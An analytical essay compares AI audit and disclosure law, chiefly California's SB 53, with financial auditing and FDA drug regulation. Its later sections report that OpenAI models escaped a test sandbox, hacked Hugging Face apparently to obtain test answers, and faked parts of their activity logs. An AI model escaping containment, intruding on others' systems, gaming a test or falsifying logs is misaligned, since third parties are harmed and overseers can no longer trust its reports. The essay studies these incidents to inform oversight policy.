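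Inspected firms have also tried to cheat. KPMG hired staff from the oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to review. Its partners then improved the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. AI auditors and regulators will face the same temptation if they recruit from each other, because a developer that learns which model inspectors will test can prepare that model for the test.

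Auditors and companies complain about the cost of inspections. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the time auditors spent testing the company's controls had risen from 3,000 hours in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and blamed the audit oversight board's demands. Board officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007. Both accounts could be right if inspectors had persuaded auditors to do what the standard already required.

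### Regulators want fewer audits

Sarbanes-Oxley shows that a verification duty can last more than 20 years, but that companies keep trying to narrow it. Congress widened the exemptions in 2010 and 2012, and the SEC widened them again in 2020. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt another 1,596 companies from the audit of controls, about 60 per cent of those now covered. The audit would apply only to companies that had been filing reports for at least five years and had at least $2 billion of shares in public hands. The SEC argues that the companies still covered would represent 93.5 per cent of the market by value, and that the full package of changes would save companies about $1.9 billion a year.

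The five-year condition would exempt some very large businesses from the audit. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC to oppose the plan in its current form, points out that GE Vernova would be exempt because General Electric spun it off recently, even though it has $144 billion of publicly held shares. An AI developer of any size would also avoid the audit for five years after first listing its shares.

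According to Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, accounting firms are lobbying to keep the SEC's audit requirement, and a rollback would threaten more than $400 million of their fees. This financial interest is a reason to be sceptical of their claims about the requirement's benefits. It also gives an established audit duty a well-funded industry to defend it, whereas the few organisations that test AI models could do little when legislators in California and New York removed the audit clauses.

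The oversight board has also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

### Where the parallel breaks

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against accounting rules that the company did not write. They also judge its controls against a recognised framework, usually one that accounting and finance bodies developed jointly. Competent auditors sometimes disagree about difficult estimates, but they agree on basics such as what counts as cash. AI auditors have no comparable rules. Illinois relies on the developer's own framework, which is a little like letting a company decide how its profit is measured.

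Much of a financial auditor's best evidence comes from outsiders such as banks, customers and suppliers, whose records should match the company's. EY could have discovered the shortfall in Wirecard's accounts years earlier by checking with one of these outsiders. By contrast, most records of a frontier model's training and testing exist only inside the company that built it.

Investors have money at stake, so many of them read accounts or pay analysts to read them, and they can sell their shares or sue if the accounts are false. The mine owners probably responded to that pressure. Investors in an AI developer also have reason to care about lawsuits and bans, but they can lose no more than the price of their shares, however much harm a catastrophe does to other people.

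Accounting errors also tend to surface eventually, when the company runs out of cash or has to correct its accounts. Researchers can then count how many clean audit opinions were wrong, but they may never be able to do the same for audits of AI safeguards.

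## Evidence from drug regulation

American law began by regulating drug labels, then required safety data before sale, and since 1962 has made companies prove to a regulator that their drugs work. A controlled trial can show whether a company's claim was true, which is seldom possible in accounting. Researchers have compared the trials that companies published with those they had to submit to the regulator, which measures quite directly what an outside check adds to a company's own account.

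### From labels to proof

The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act was mainly a disclosure law. Manufacturers had to name on the label any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including opium and alcohol. According to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history of testing under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), this requirement alone led many manufacturers to stop using such ingredients. This supports disclosure, although chemists could test the contents of a bottle and officials could seize it if the label was wrong.

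Claims that a drug worked were harder to police. From 1912 the law banned false claims of this kind only if the seller intended to defraud. In the 1930s the FDA seized Banbar, a mixture of milk sugar and horsetail sold as a cure for diabetes, and the seller produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The seller still won, because the court found no intent to defraud.

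In 1937 an untested liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. The FDA could act against it only because its name, "elixir", wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. The following year Congress required companies to submit safety data before selling a new drug. A company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended the review. Even that was stricter than the EU's AI Act, which has no waiting period.

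The 1938 law did not require evidence that a drug worked. Companies often gave samples to local doctors and sent the doctors' replies to the FDA. The agency's chief counsel later recalled a typical reply: "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

Congress changed this after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it because the company had too little evidence on long-term toxicity. The company still distributed it to nearly 20,000 American patients as an experimental drug, and the FDA identified 17 cases of birth defects in the United States, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

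Under the 1962 amendments, a company can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it, and the company must provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, points out that experts doubt the amendments would have kept thalidomide off the market. This is a fair objection to the usual story, because Kelsey used powers that the FDA already had, and the amendments mainly added a requirement to prove effectiveness, when thalidomide's main fault was that it was dangerous.

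Congress didn't define an adequate study, and the FDA published detailed rules only in 1970. For eight years, companies therefore had to prove their claims without a settled standard of proof. This partly answers the objection that AI audits must wait for settled standards. But medical researchers already had a widely admired method, the randomised trial, which British researchers had used to test streptomycin in the 1940s. AI evaluators have no equally accepted way to show that a safeguard works.

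### The review of drugs already on sale

The amendments also made the FDA re-examine the drugs it had cleared for safety alone between 1938 and 1962. From 1966 to 1969, thirty panels, each with six outside experts, assessed about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses. They judged only 12 per cent of the drugs effective for everything the manufacturer claimed. After collecting more data, the FDA concluded that about a third of the 1938–1962 drugs were ineffective.

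Doctors had been prescribing some of these drugs for more than 20 years, but experience in the market had not revealed that they were ineffective. "Ineffective" here means that the manufacturer lacked good evidence that the drug worked, and some of the drugs may have worked a little. Even so, manufacturers had a strong incentive to produce that evidence if they could.

Removing the drugs was slow. Courts blocked the FDA's first attempts, including one against Panalba, a combination drug made by Upjohn. The agency then required manufacturers to have positive results from at least two clinical studies before they could get a hearing. By the end of 1971, the FDA had dealt with dozens of hearing requests and had not found sufficient evidence in any of them. According to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the agency was still issuing final decisions in April 2022, and companies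 may keep selling drugs whose cases remain open. A regulator evidently finds it much easier to refuse a new product than to withdraw one that people already use. Withdrawal would be harder still for an AI model whose weights anyone can download.

### Peltzman and the drugs that never arrived

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments had done more harm than good. He used trends in the drug market before 1962 to predict how many new chemical compounds companies would have introduced without the law. He estimated that it had cut the number from 41 a year to 16, and that the loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their prescriptions (Mulligan 2021, *Peltzman Revisited*).

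To measure the benefit, Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors, sales of new drugs would have fallen as doctors learned the truth. He found little sign of such a decline. According to Seidman's summary in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, he estimated that fewer ineffective drugs saved about $100 million a year, against costs of $350 million to $450 million from less innovation, information and competition.

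The weak point is the assumption that doctors learn from experience whether a drug works. A doctor who treats twenty depressed patients will see some recover whatever the pill contains, and can't tell which of them would have recovered anyway. Steady sales may therefore reflect doctors' belief in a drug rather than its effectiveness. Peltzman's sources classed fewer than 10 per cent of new compounds as ineffective, while the official review classed about a third of the products it covered that way. Part of the gap may arise because the review included many products that combined older ingredients. The review also required controlled studies, whereas Peltzman relied on the judgement of hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association.

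Peltzman also attributed the entire shortfall in new drugs to the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, tried to separate the law's effect from other causes by comparing the United States with Britain. British companies worked with the same science and faced the same alarm over thalidomide, but did not have to prove effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new compounds per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and sixfold in the United States. Grabowski and colleagues concluded that American regulation had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. They deliberately used a method that leaned towards a low estimate. Regulation therefore made new drugs more expensive to develop, but other causes contributed too.

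Some of the delay came from how the FDA worked. It approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff told Seidman that one sceptical official had been able to block them. An FDA commissioner complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency had approved but none on its failure to approve one. An official who approves a harmful drug can expect public blame, while patients who might have benefited from an unapproved drug usually don't know it. Any authority that could stop an AI release would probably face the same pressure.

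The FDA sped up after pharmacologists showed that British patients were getting useful drugs sooner. In 1992, a reform let it collect fees from companies in return for meeting deadlines. Research that Mulligan cites found that this brought large gains with little loss of safety, so a strict standard need not make review very slow.

### The same trials in journals and in the regulator's files

In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared what companies had chosen to publish about 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what the FDA's reviewers had found when they checked the results. The comparison was possible because a company seeking approval must give the FDA the results of all its relevant trials, including those that failed.

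The FDA judged 38 of the 74 antidepressant trials positive, and journals published all but one of them. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look successful. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, when about half had. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* reports that the drugs' average effect was 32 per cent larger in the published trials than in the full set. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* shows that using the FDA's data reduced the apparent benefit of fluoxetine by 10 per cent and that of nefazodone by 41 per cent.

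*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases*, which added newer trials to the sample, reports that articles made ten negative trials look positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or swapping the main outcome for a secondary one. A ban on false statements would probably have caught few of these cases, because most of the articles did not need a false number to mislead.

Missing trials matter because a trial can succeed by luck. A trial of a drug that does nothing still has about a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a benefit. Two such trials would both succeed about once in 1,600 cases, but at least two out of seven would succeed about once in 83. A reader who sees only two successes can't tell whether two trials were run or seven.

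Publication of antidepressant trials has since become more honest. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported 47 per cent of the negative trials in line with the FDA's conclusions, compared with about a tenth for the older drugs, and exaggerated the average effect by half as much. New registration rules may have helped, but so may the size of the newer trials, which were about three times as large. The old pattern persisted for at least one drug, vilazodone. Journals published both of its positive trials and none of its five negative ones.

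The FDA knew about vilazodone's failed trials but approved the drug because its usual standard requires two convincing trials and does not limit the number of unsuccessful ones. Its reviewers gave a more accurate account than the journals, but patients could still get a drug that had failed in most of its trials. An outside assessor of AI models could likewise report every result correctly but still apply a lenient standard.

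### Registering trials before the results are known

Trial registration is closer to a pure disclosure duty. On ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, the researcher states what the trial will measure and later posts the results. The National Library of Medicine checks the quality of each entry, but nobody routinely compares it with patients' records. Like an AI developer writing a safety framework, the researcher chooses what to commit to. Readers can then notice if the researcher later changes the main outcome being measured.

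*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, when researchers did not register trials before publication, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. From 2000, when researchers registered every trial, only 2 of 25 did. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other measure, so almost half could have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterwards.

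Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't show that registration caused this change. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to stand out, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Eighteen of the 25 later trials they list first received funding before the registry opened in 2000, so registration can't have influenced their original design, though it could still have discouraged researchers from switching outcomes at the end.

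By contrast, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of cancer drugs favoured the new drug as often as unregistered ones. It suggests this may be because companies registered their most promising trials early. Leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005, but *Registration of published randomized trials* found that only 52 per cent of published trials were registered in 2015, up from 25 per cent in 2005.

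### A reporting law that nobody enforced

In 2007 Congress required researchers to register many trials of drugs and medical devices and to post the results within a year of collecting the main data. The law does not cover the earliest safety trials in people. Regulations that took effect in January 2017 set out the details.

Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. They found that 64 per cent had reported results, but only 41 per cent had done so on time. Drug companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Compliance had stopped improving by mid-2018, and the government had not fined anyone.

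The FDA can fine a sponsor that fails to report clinical trial data up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, and up to $10,000 a day if the sponsor still doesn't comply after a formal notice. It can also publish the notice, and the sponsor can lose federal grants, as McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* explains. For a drug that earns $1 billion a year, a year of daily fines would come to less than 0.5 per cent of revenue.

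An FDA analysis found that 29.6 per cent of eligible studies had still not submitted results by 2026, according to Citeline's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). That was down from 36 per cent in 2020, but the two analyses probably counted different trials. On 30 March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials, asking for "voluntary compliance". Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, contrast that phrase with a legal duty that had existed for years. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, as Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

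The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford publishes a running count of compliance on its website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, and the FDA does not publish its own. Anyone can see that a trial has finished and that its results are missing, so violations of this law are unusually easy to detect. A developer's failure to follow its AI safety framework is much harder to detect.

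The duty still seems to have had some effect. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* studied overdue trials, almost all outside the American law, and found that 89.6 per cent had no results on the registry. Universities report more slowly than companies, and some may have published their results elsewhere, so the law can't explain the whole difference between these trials and those it covers.

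### Side effects that never reach the regulator

The 1962 amendments also require manufacturers to record harmful events associated with their drugs and report them promptly. Companies must now report a serious and unexpected event within 15 days of learning of it. But they depend on others to tell them about these events. A patient may not connect a symptom with a drug, and a busy doctor may not report it. Reporting by doctors is usually voluntary in the United States.

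Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared official reports with a fuller count, such as one from close monitoring of patients. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94 per cent. In several hospital studies, doctors were no more likely to report serious reactions than other reactions.

Drug companies sometimes miss the deadline for reporting serious and unexpected adverse events to the FDA. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2016) examined about 1.6 million reports and found that roughly one in ten was late. Reports involving a death were more likely to be late. Each report contains the date the company received the information, so the researchers could measure delays, but they could not count events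 that companies never reported.

AI developers may miss fewer incidents than drug companies, because they can search their own logs and don't depend on doctors to report them. But developers also decide whether an event meets a narrow legal definition, and a user harmed through a model may never contact them. If AI incident reports were even half as incomplete as drug reports, a state could learn very little about the true number of incidents from its annual count.

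### Factory inspections with and without warning

FDA inspectors usually arrive at American drug factories unannounced, but for years they gave most foreign factories weeks of notice. The agency said in May 2025 that, despite the notice, it found serious deficiencies abroad more than twice as often as at home, and it would make more surprise visits to foreign factories. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of notice, since foreign factories may have been worse.

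In 2014 the FDA began a trial programme of inspecting factories in India with little or no warning. The share of inspections that ended in the most serious finding rose by almost 60 per cent, according to Katherine Eban's *Bottle of Lies* (2019), a journalist's account of fraud in the generic drug industry. The FDA ended the programme the following year. The trial had no comparison group, and inspectors already had reason to be suspicious because the Indian company Ranbaxy had recently admitted to selling substandard drugs.

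In the best-designed study of surprise inspections, *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (2017), Lars Ehlers and colleagues randomly assigned Danish hospitals to visits with or without warning. They found no significant difference in the failings that inspectors recorded. Hospital staff can't easily fix a weak procedure in a few weeks, whereas a factory manager who has been faking test results can destroy the evidence in an afternoon. Surprise inspections therefore seem most useful where the records are in doubt, as they would be if an AI developer could edit its test logs before an auditor arrived.

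An unannounced inspection of a manufacturer won't catch data that someone else falsified. In June 2026 the FDA warned drug companies about outside testing laboratories that falsify results, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. Drug companies usually hire these laboratories themselves, which is another reason for caution about having audited companies pay their auditors.

### Where the parallel breaks

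A drug's compound stays the same after the company tests it, and doctors can measure its effects by counting deaths or strokes or by scoring patients on a depression scale. An AI developer, by contrast, can change a model after its release, and users can combine it with tools that nobody tested. There is also no agreed measure of how much a model adds to the risk of a pandemic.

Even drug trials reveal little about very rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. The FDA learns more after approval, when millions of people may take the drug. Most drug injuries affect one person at a time, but an AI catastrophe would harm many people at once, so nobody could safely learn the frequency of AI catastrophes this way.

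The greatest legal difference between drug regulation and AI audit law is that the FDA can keep a drug off the market. A company earns nothing from a new drug until the FDA approves it, so it has a strong reason to run the trials reviewers want and hand over the results. No AI audit law yet lets an auditor block a release, although the proposed FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce block one in an emergency.

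Drug companies seem to meet deadlines less reliably once they can sell the product. Hilzenrath (2026) reported in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* that hundreds of the studies the agency had required after approval were behind schedule. Companies do finish many of them eventually. In *Study* (2026), RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, summarised other research that found companies had completed their follow-up duties for nearly nine out of ten of the drugs it covered.

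Some researchers want AI regulators to have the FDA's power to approve products. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for an approval system for frontier models, but says governments should first pursue several other reforms to make the system workable. Slow reviews would be a serious problem. The FDA's average approval time rose from about seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to Grabowski and colleagues. A review of that length would outlast several generations of AI models, so an AI regulator would need to decide much faster, probably with less evidence than the FDA requires.

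## What frontier developers did once disclosure became law

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so there is less than a year of evidence. So far it consists of the companies' successive frameworks, a complaint that one developer broke its own rules, and a serious incident that the law did not require anyone to report.

### Frameworks before and after the law

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had safety frameworks before California required them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a final version that August. All five had promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would write one, so the law is not the reason the documents exist.

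In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, and said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would continue as a voluntary policy. A company with two documents can state its ambitions in one and its legally binding commitments in the other. If it broke a promise made only in the voluntary policy, it might not violate SB 53's rule on frameworks, although the law's ban on misleading statements could still apply.

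Some frameworks had become broader or more specific before SB 53 took effect. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. The European Union's code of practice, which Google had signed that summer, requires signatories to cover manipulation, but California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention it. European law is therefore the likelier reason for the addition. xAI's August 2025 framework set a target for its models of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. xAI had signed the code's safety chapter a few weeks earlier, though SB 53 was also before the legislature by then.

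Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain red lines, according to the latest findings of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies. KQED summarised the findings in a July 2026 article, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The institute has long campaigned for slower AI development, so it had reason to look hard for such changes, but anyone can check the finding by comparing the companies' documents.

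Anthropic's change came closest to the law's start date. Its original policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, the company replaced that commitment with a much more conditional one and promised to publish regular risk reports.

Competition explains these changes better than the prediction that companies will soften promises once a court can enforce them, although the timing fits that prediction. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would achieve little if its rivals carried on. It had also written a separate document for SB 53, so keeping the old pledge in its voluntary policy would have added little legal risk. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, five months before Governor Newsom signed the law, so that it could adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous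 model without comparable ones. A maximum fine of $1 million seems too small to have caused changes at four companies, though their lawyers may still have preferred looser wording.

### What the transparency scores measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a developer one point for each of 100 items it discloses. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40 points, down from an average of 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed some of the items and added companies, including xAI, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the same companies were disclosing much less. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

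Many of the items concern training data, computing power and how people use the models. SB 53 hardly covers these subjects, so a developer could comply fully with it and still score badly.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is closer to the law's subject. A panel of experts grades each company on its risk assessments, safety frameworks, governance and other practices. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The grades reflect both what a company discloses and what the panel thinks of its conduct, so a better grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company has published more.

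Both sets of scores came out just before SB 53 took effect, so they provide a baseline for later editions but cannot show what the law has changed. They also rely heavily on companies' own statements. The scorers do not inspect test records, so a developer that skipped testing one model could still get credit for its stated policy of testing them all.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model in that category could help someone do significant damage by hacking.

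OpenAI's framework required models with high cybersecurity risk to have special safeguards, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. The company's tests had indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and its internal Safety Advisory Group had reached the same conclusion.

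If a high cybersecurity rating alone triggers the safeguards in OpenAI's framework, the company broke the framework, and its good faith would not be a defence under SB 53. If the model must also have long-range autonomy, OpenAI complied only if its judgement about autonomy was sound. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

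OpenAI published its explanation when it released the model, so it did not invent the narrower reading in response to the complaint. But a safety report is an odd place to settle what a framework means. If the report narrowed the rule instead of explaining it, OpenAI arguably should have published a revised framework with its reasons. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said he had read the relevant documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

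The Midas Project could make its complaint only because it could compare a published framework with a published risk rating. It could not see the autonomy tests or the advisory group's discussion, and nobody independent is known to have examined them for this purpose. An auditor with access could have asked how staff had interpreted the clause before the release.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No later action on the complaint is publicly known. OpenAI responded to the publicity by explaining and defending its decision, but it is not reported to have changed the model and apparently added no safeguards.

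### Who learned of the Hugging Face hack, and when

The summer's incident was much more serious. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally prevent cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. They escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

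Information about the hack came out in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI | Its agents were behaving irregularly | Its own monitoring |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | Someone had broken into its systems | Its own detection |
| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face had suffered an automated attack | Hugging Face |
| By 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible | Its own investigation |
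| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models had carried out the attack | OpenAI |
| Late August | The public | How the agents had behaved in part of June and July | Outside researchers whom OpenAI admitted |

KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI linked it to the test. *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Insurance Journal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted. A duty to report within 15 days of discovery does little good if the developer doesn't know what its models are doing.

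OpenAI had earlier warnings. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Reuters later connected OpenAI's agents to the previously undisclosed hijacking of a German website that month. It is still unclear how much OpenAI's managers understood before July.

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research could not settle that question in their late August report. OpenAI limited their inquiry to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. At its request, they also agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards had been, how extensive the security failures were, or how well the company had responded. Their report is a checked account of what the agents did during those days, but the public has only OpenAI's account of how the company handled the incident.

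California law did not require OpenAI to disclose the hack. But Hugging Face had already published its own account and the FBI knew about the attack, so OpenAI risked being identified by someone else. A day earlier, OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed another escape, in which a model posted on the software site GitHub. That disclosure makes it more plausible that OpenAI would have admitted the Hugging Face hack without pressure, but outsiders might also have found the public GitHub post.

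### Why the hack fell below California's threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Three of the law's four categories are fairly easy to rule out. The categories for stolen model weights and loss of control require death or physical injury, and neither is known to have occurred. The damage appears to have been far below the $1 billion at which it would count as catastrophic.

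The category for deceiving the developer is less clear. According to Mission Local, the outside researchers found that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Deception counts under SB 53 only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so falsifying logs was arguably not the behaviour it was meant to provoke. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Even on the narrower reading, someone would have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and the state does not appear to have explained publicly how it assessed this.

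The threshold was narrow partly because legislators amended the bill late in its passage. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the 2025 amendments limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. An earlier version might have covered more near misses, but it is hard to say whether it would have covered this one.

Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. This is plausible because the bill defined a safety incident to include a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It did not require an injury. OpenAI might still have disputed that the risk had increased, and the 72-hour deadline would have begun only when the company learned of the incident or had good reason to believe one had occurred.

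### What changed after the hack

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). SB 53 did not require those disclosures either. In its July article, KQED listed Meta among the companies that had revealed no such event. Publicity about one company's failure probably prompted the others to search their records or admit what they already knew. The prospect of exposure by another victim or journalist may have had the same effect.

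By its own account, OpenAI also changed its behaviour and not just its paperwork. In August it said it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems. It paused some internal work on Astra, a forthcoming model, until it had stronger security controls (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company said the new safeguards took "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

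The Astra pause is the most plausible example of SB 53 affecting a developer's conduct. OpenAI had determined that the model reached a critical level of cybersecurity risk. The 2025 version of its framework called for safeguards during development at that level, and SB 53 legally required OpenAI to follow the framework. Continuing without those safeguards would have risked a clear violation.

But OpenAI had several other reasons to pause. Its models had broken into another company a month earlier, and it still did not fully understand how to prevent another break-in. It was also preparing to list its shares and had to reassure investors, and it could have lost business customers to a competitor. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local.

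Officials outside California also applied pressure. In a letter dated 4 August and published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), a coalition of states criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. Later that month the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent formal questions on 24 August. Those powers were a more serious financial threat than California's fines, but they took effect after OpenAI had disclosed the hack, so they explain the company's later caution better than they explain the disclosure.

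The hack is the simplest common cause. According to Constantin, it also led OpenAI to begin rewriting its safety framework. SB 53 does not require the new version to be stricter.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, to prevent models from getting around a company's internal controls. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law.

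OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face hack would qualify. A model that deceived its own developer without touching anyone else's systems would not, and a model that only posted something on a public website probably would not either. The proposal would require developers to monitor their models more closely, but the published request did not include an independent check of that monitoring.

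The request could also help OpenAI commercially. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could create a regulatory "moat", because established companies can afford extra staff and monitoring more easily than new ones. OpenAI made a similar argument to Newsom in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules, warning that early-stage companies often could not afford the compliance costs that large firms could.

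The new duties would give little protection from competition as long as they applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Google, Anthropic and competitors of similar size would have to pay, but start-ups would not. Kimura's argument would be stronger if legislators later extended the duties to smaller developers. Kimura, whose company specialises in AI control systems and might gain customers from a monitoring requirement, also said that the protections may be needed.

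Other self-interested explanations are possible. OpenAI had already begun paying for stronger safeguards, and a law would make its rivals pay for them too. Supporting regulation might also improve its standing with investigators and investors. These motives don't make the proposal bad, since a rule can benefit a company and also make the public safer. The timing suggests that the hack changed OpenAI's position, because the company had made no such request in the almost eight months that SB 53 had been in force.

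### From an investigation to a lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, responded with powers that did not depend on an incident report. His office opened a formal investigation into the hack and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

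OpenAI told the investigators that it knew of 80 incidents in which it had lost control of its models and they had reached other organisations' networks or websites, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). Bonta said the company had not provided the details his office needed to evaluate them. Some of the incidents may have been minor, and some may have happened before SB 53 took effect. Still, by asking OpenAI, officials learned of many more failures than the public knew about.

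On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state also seeks damages, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

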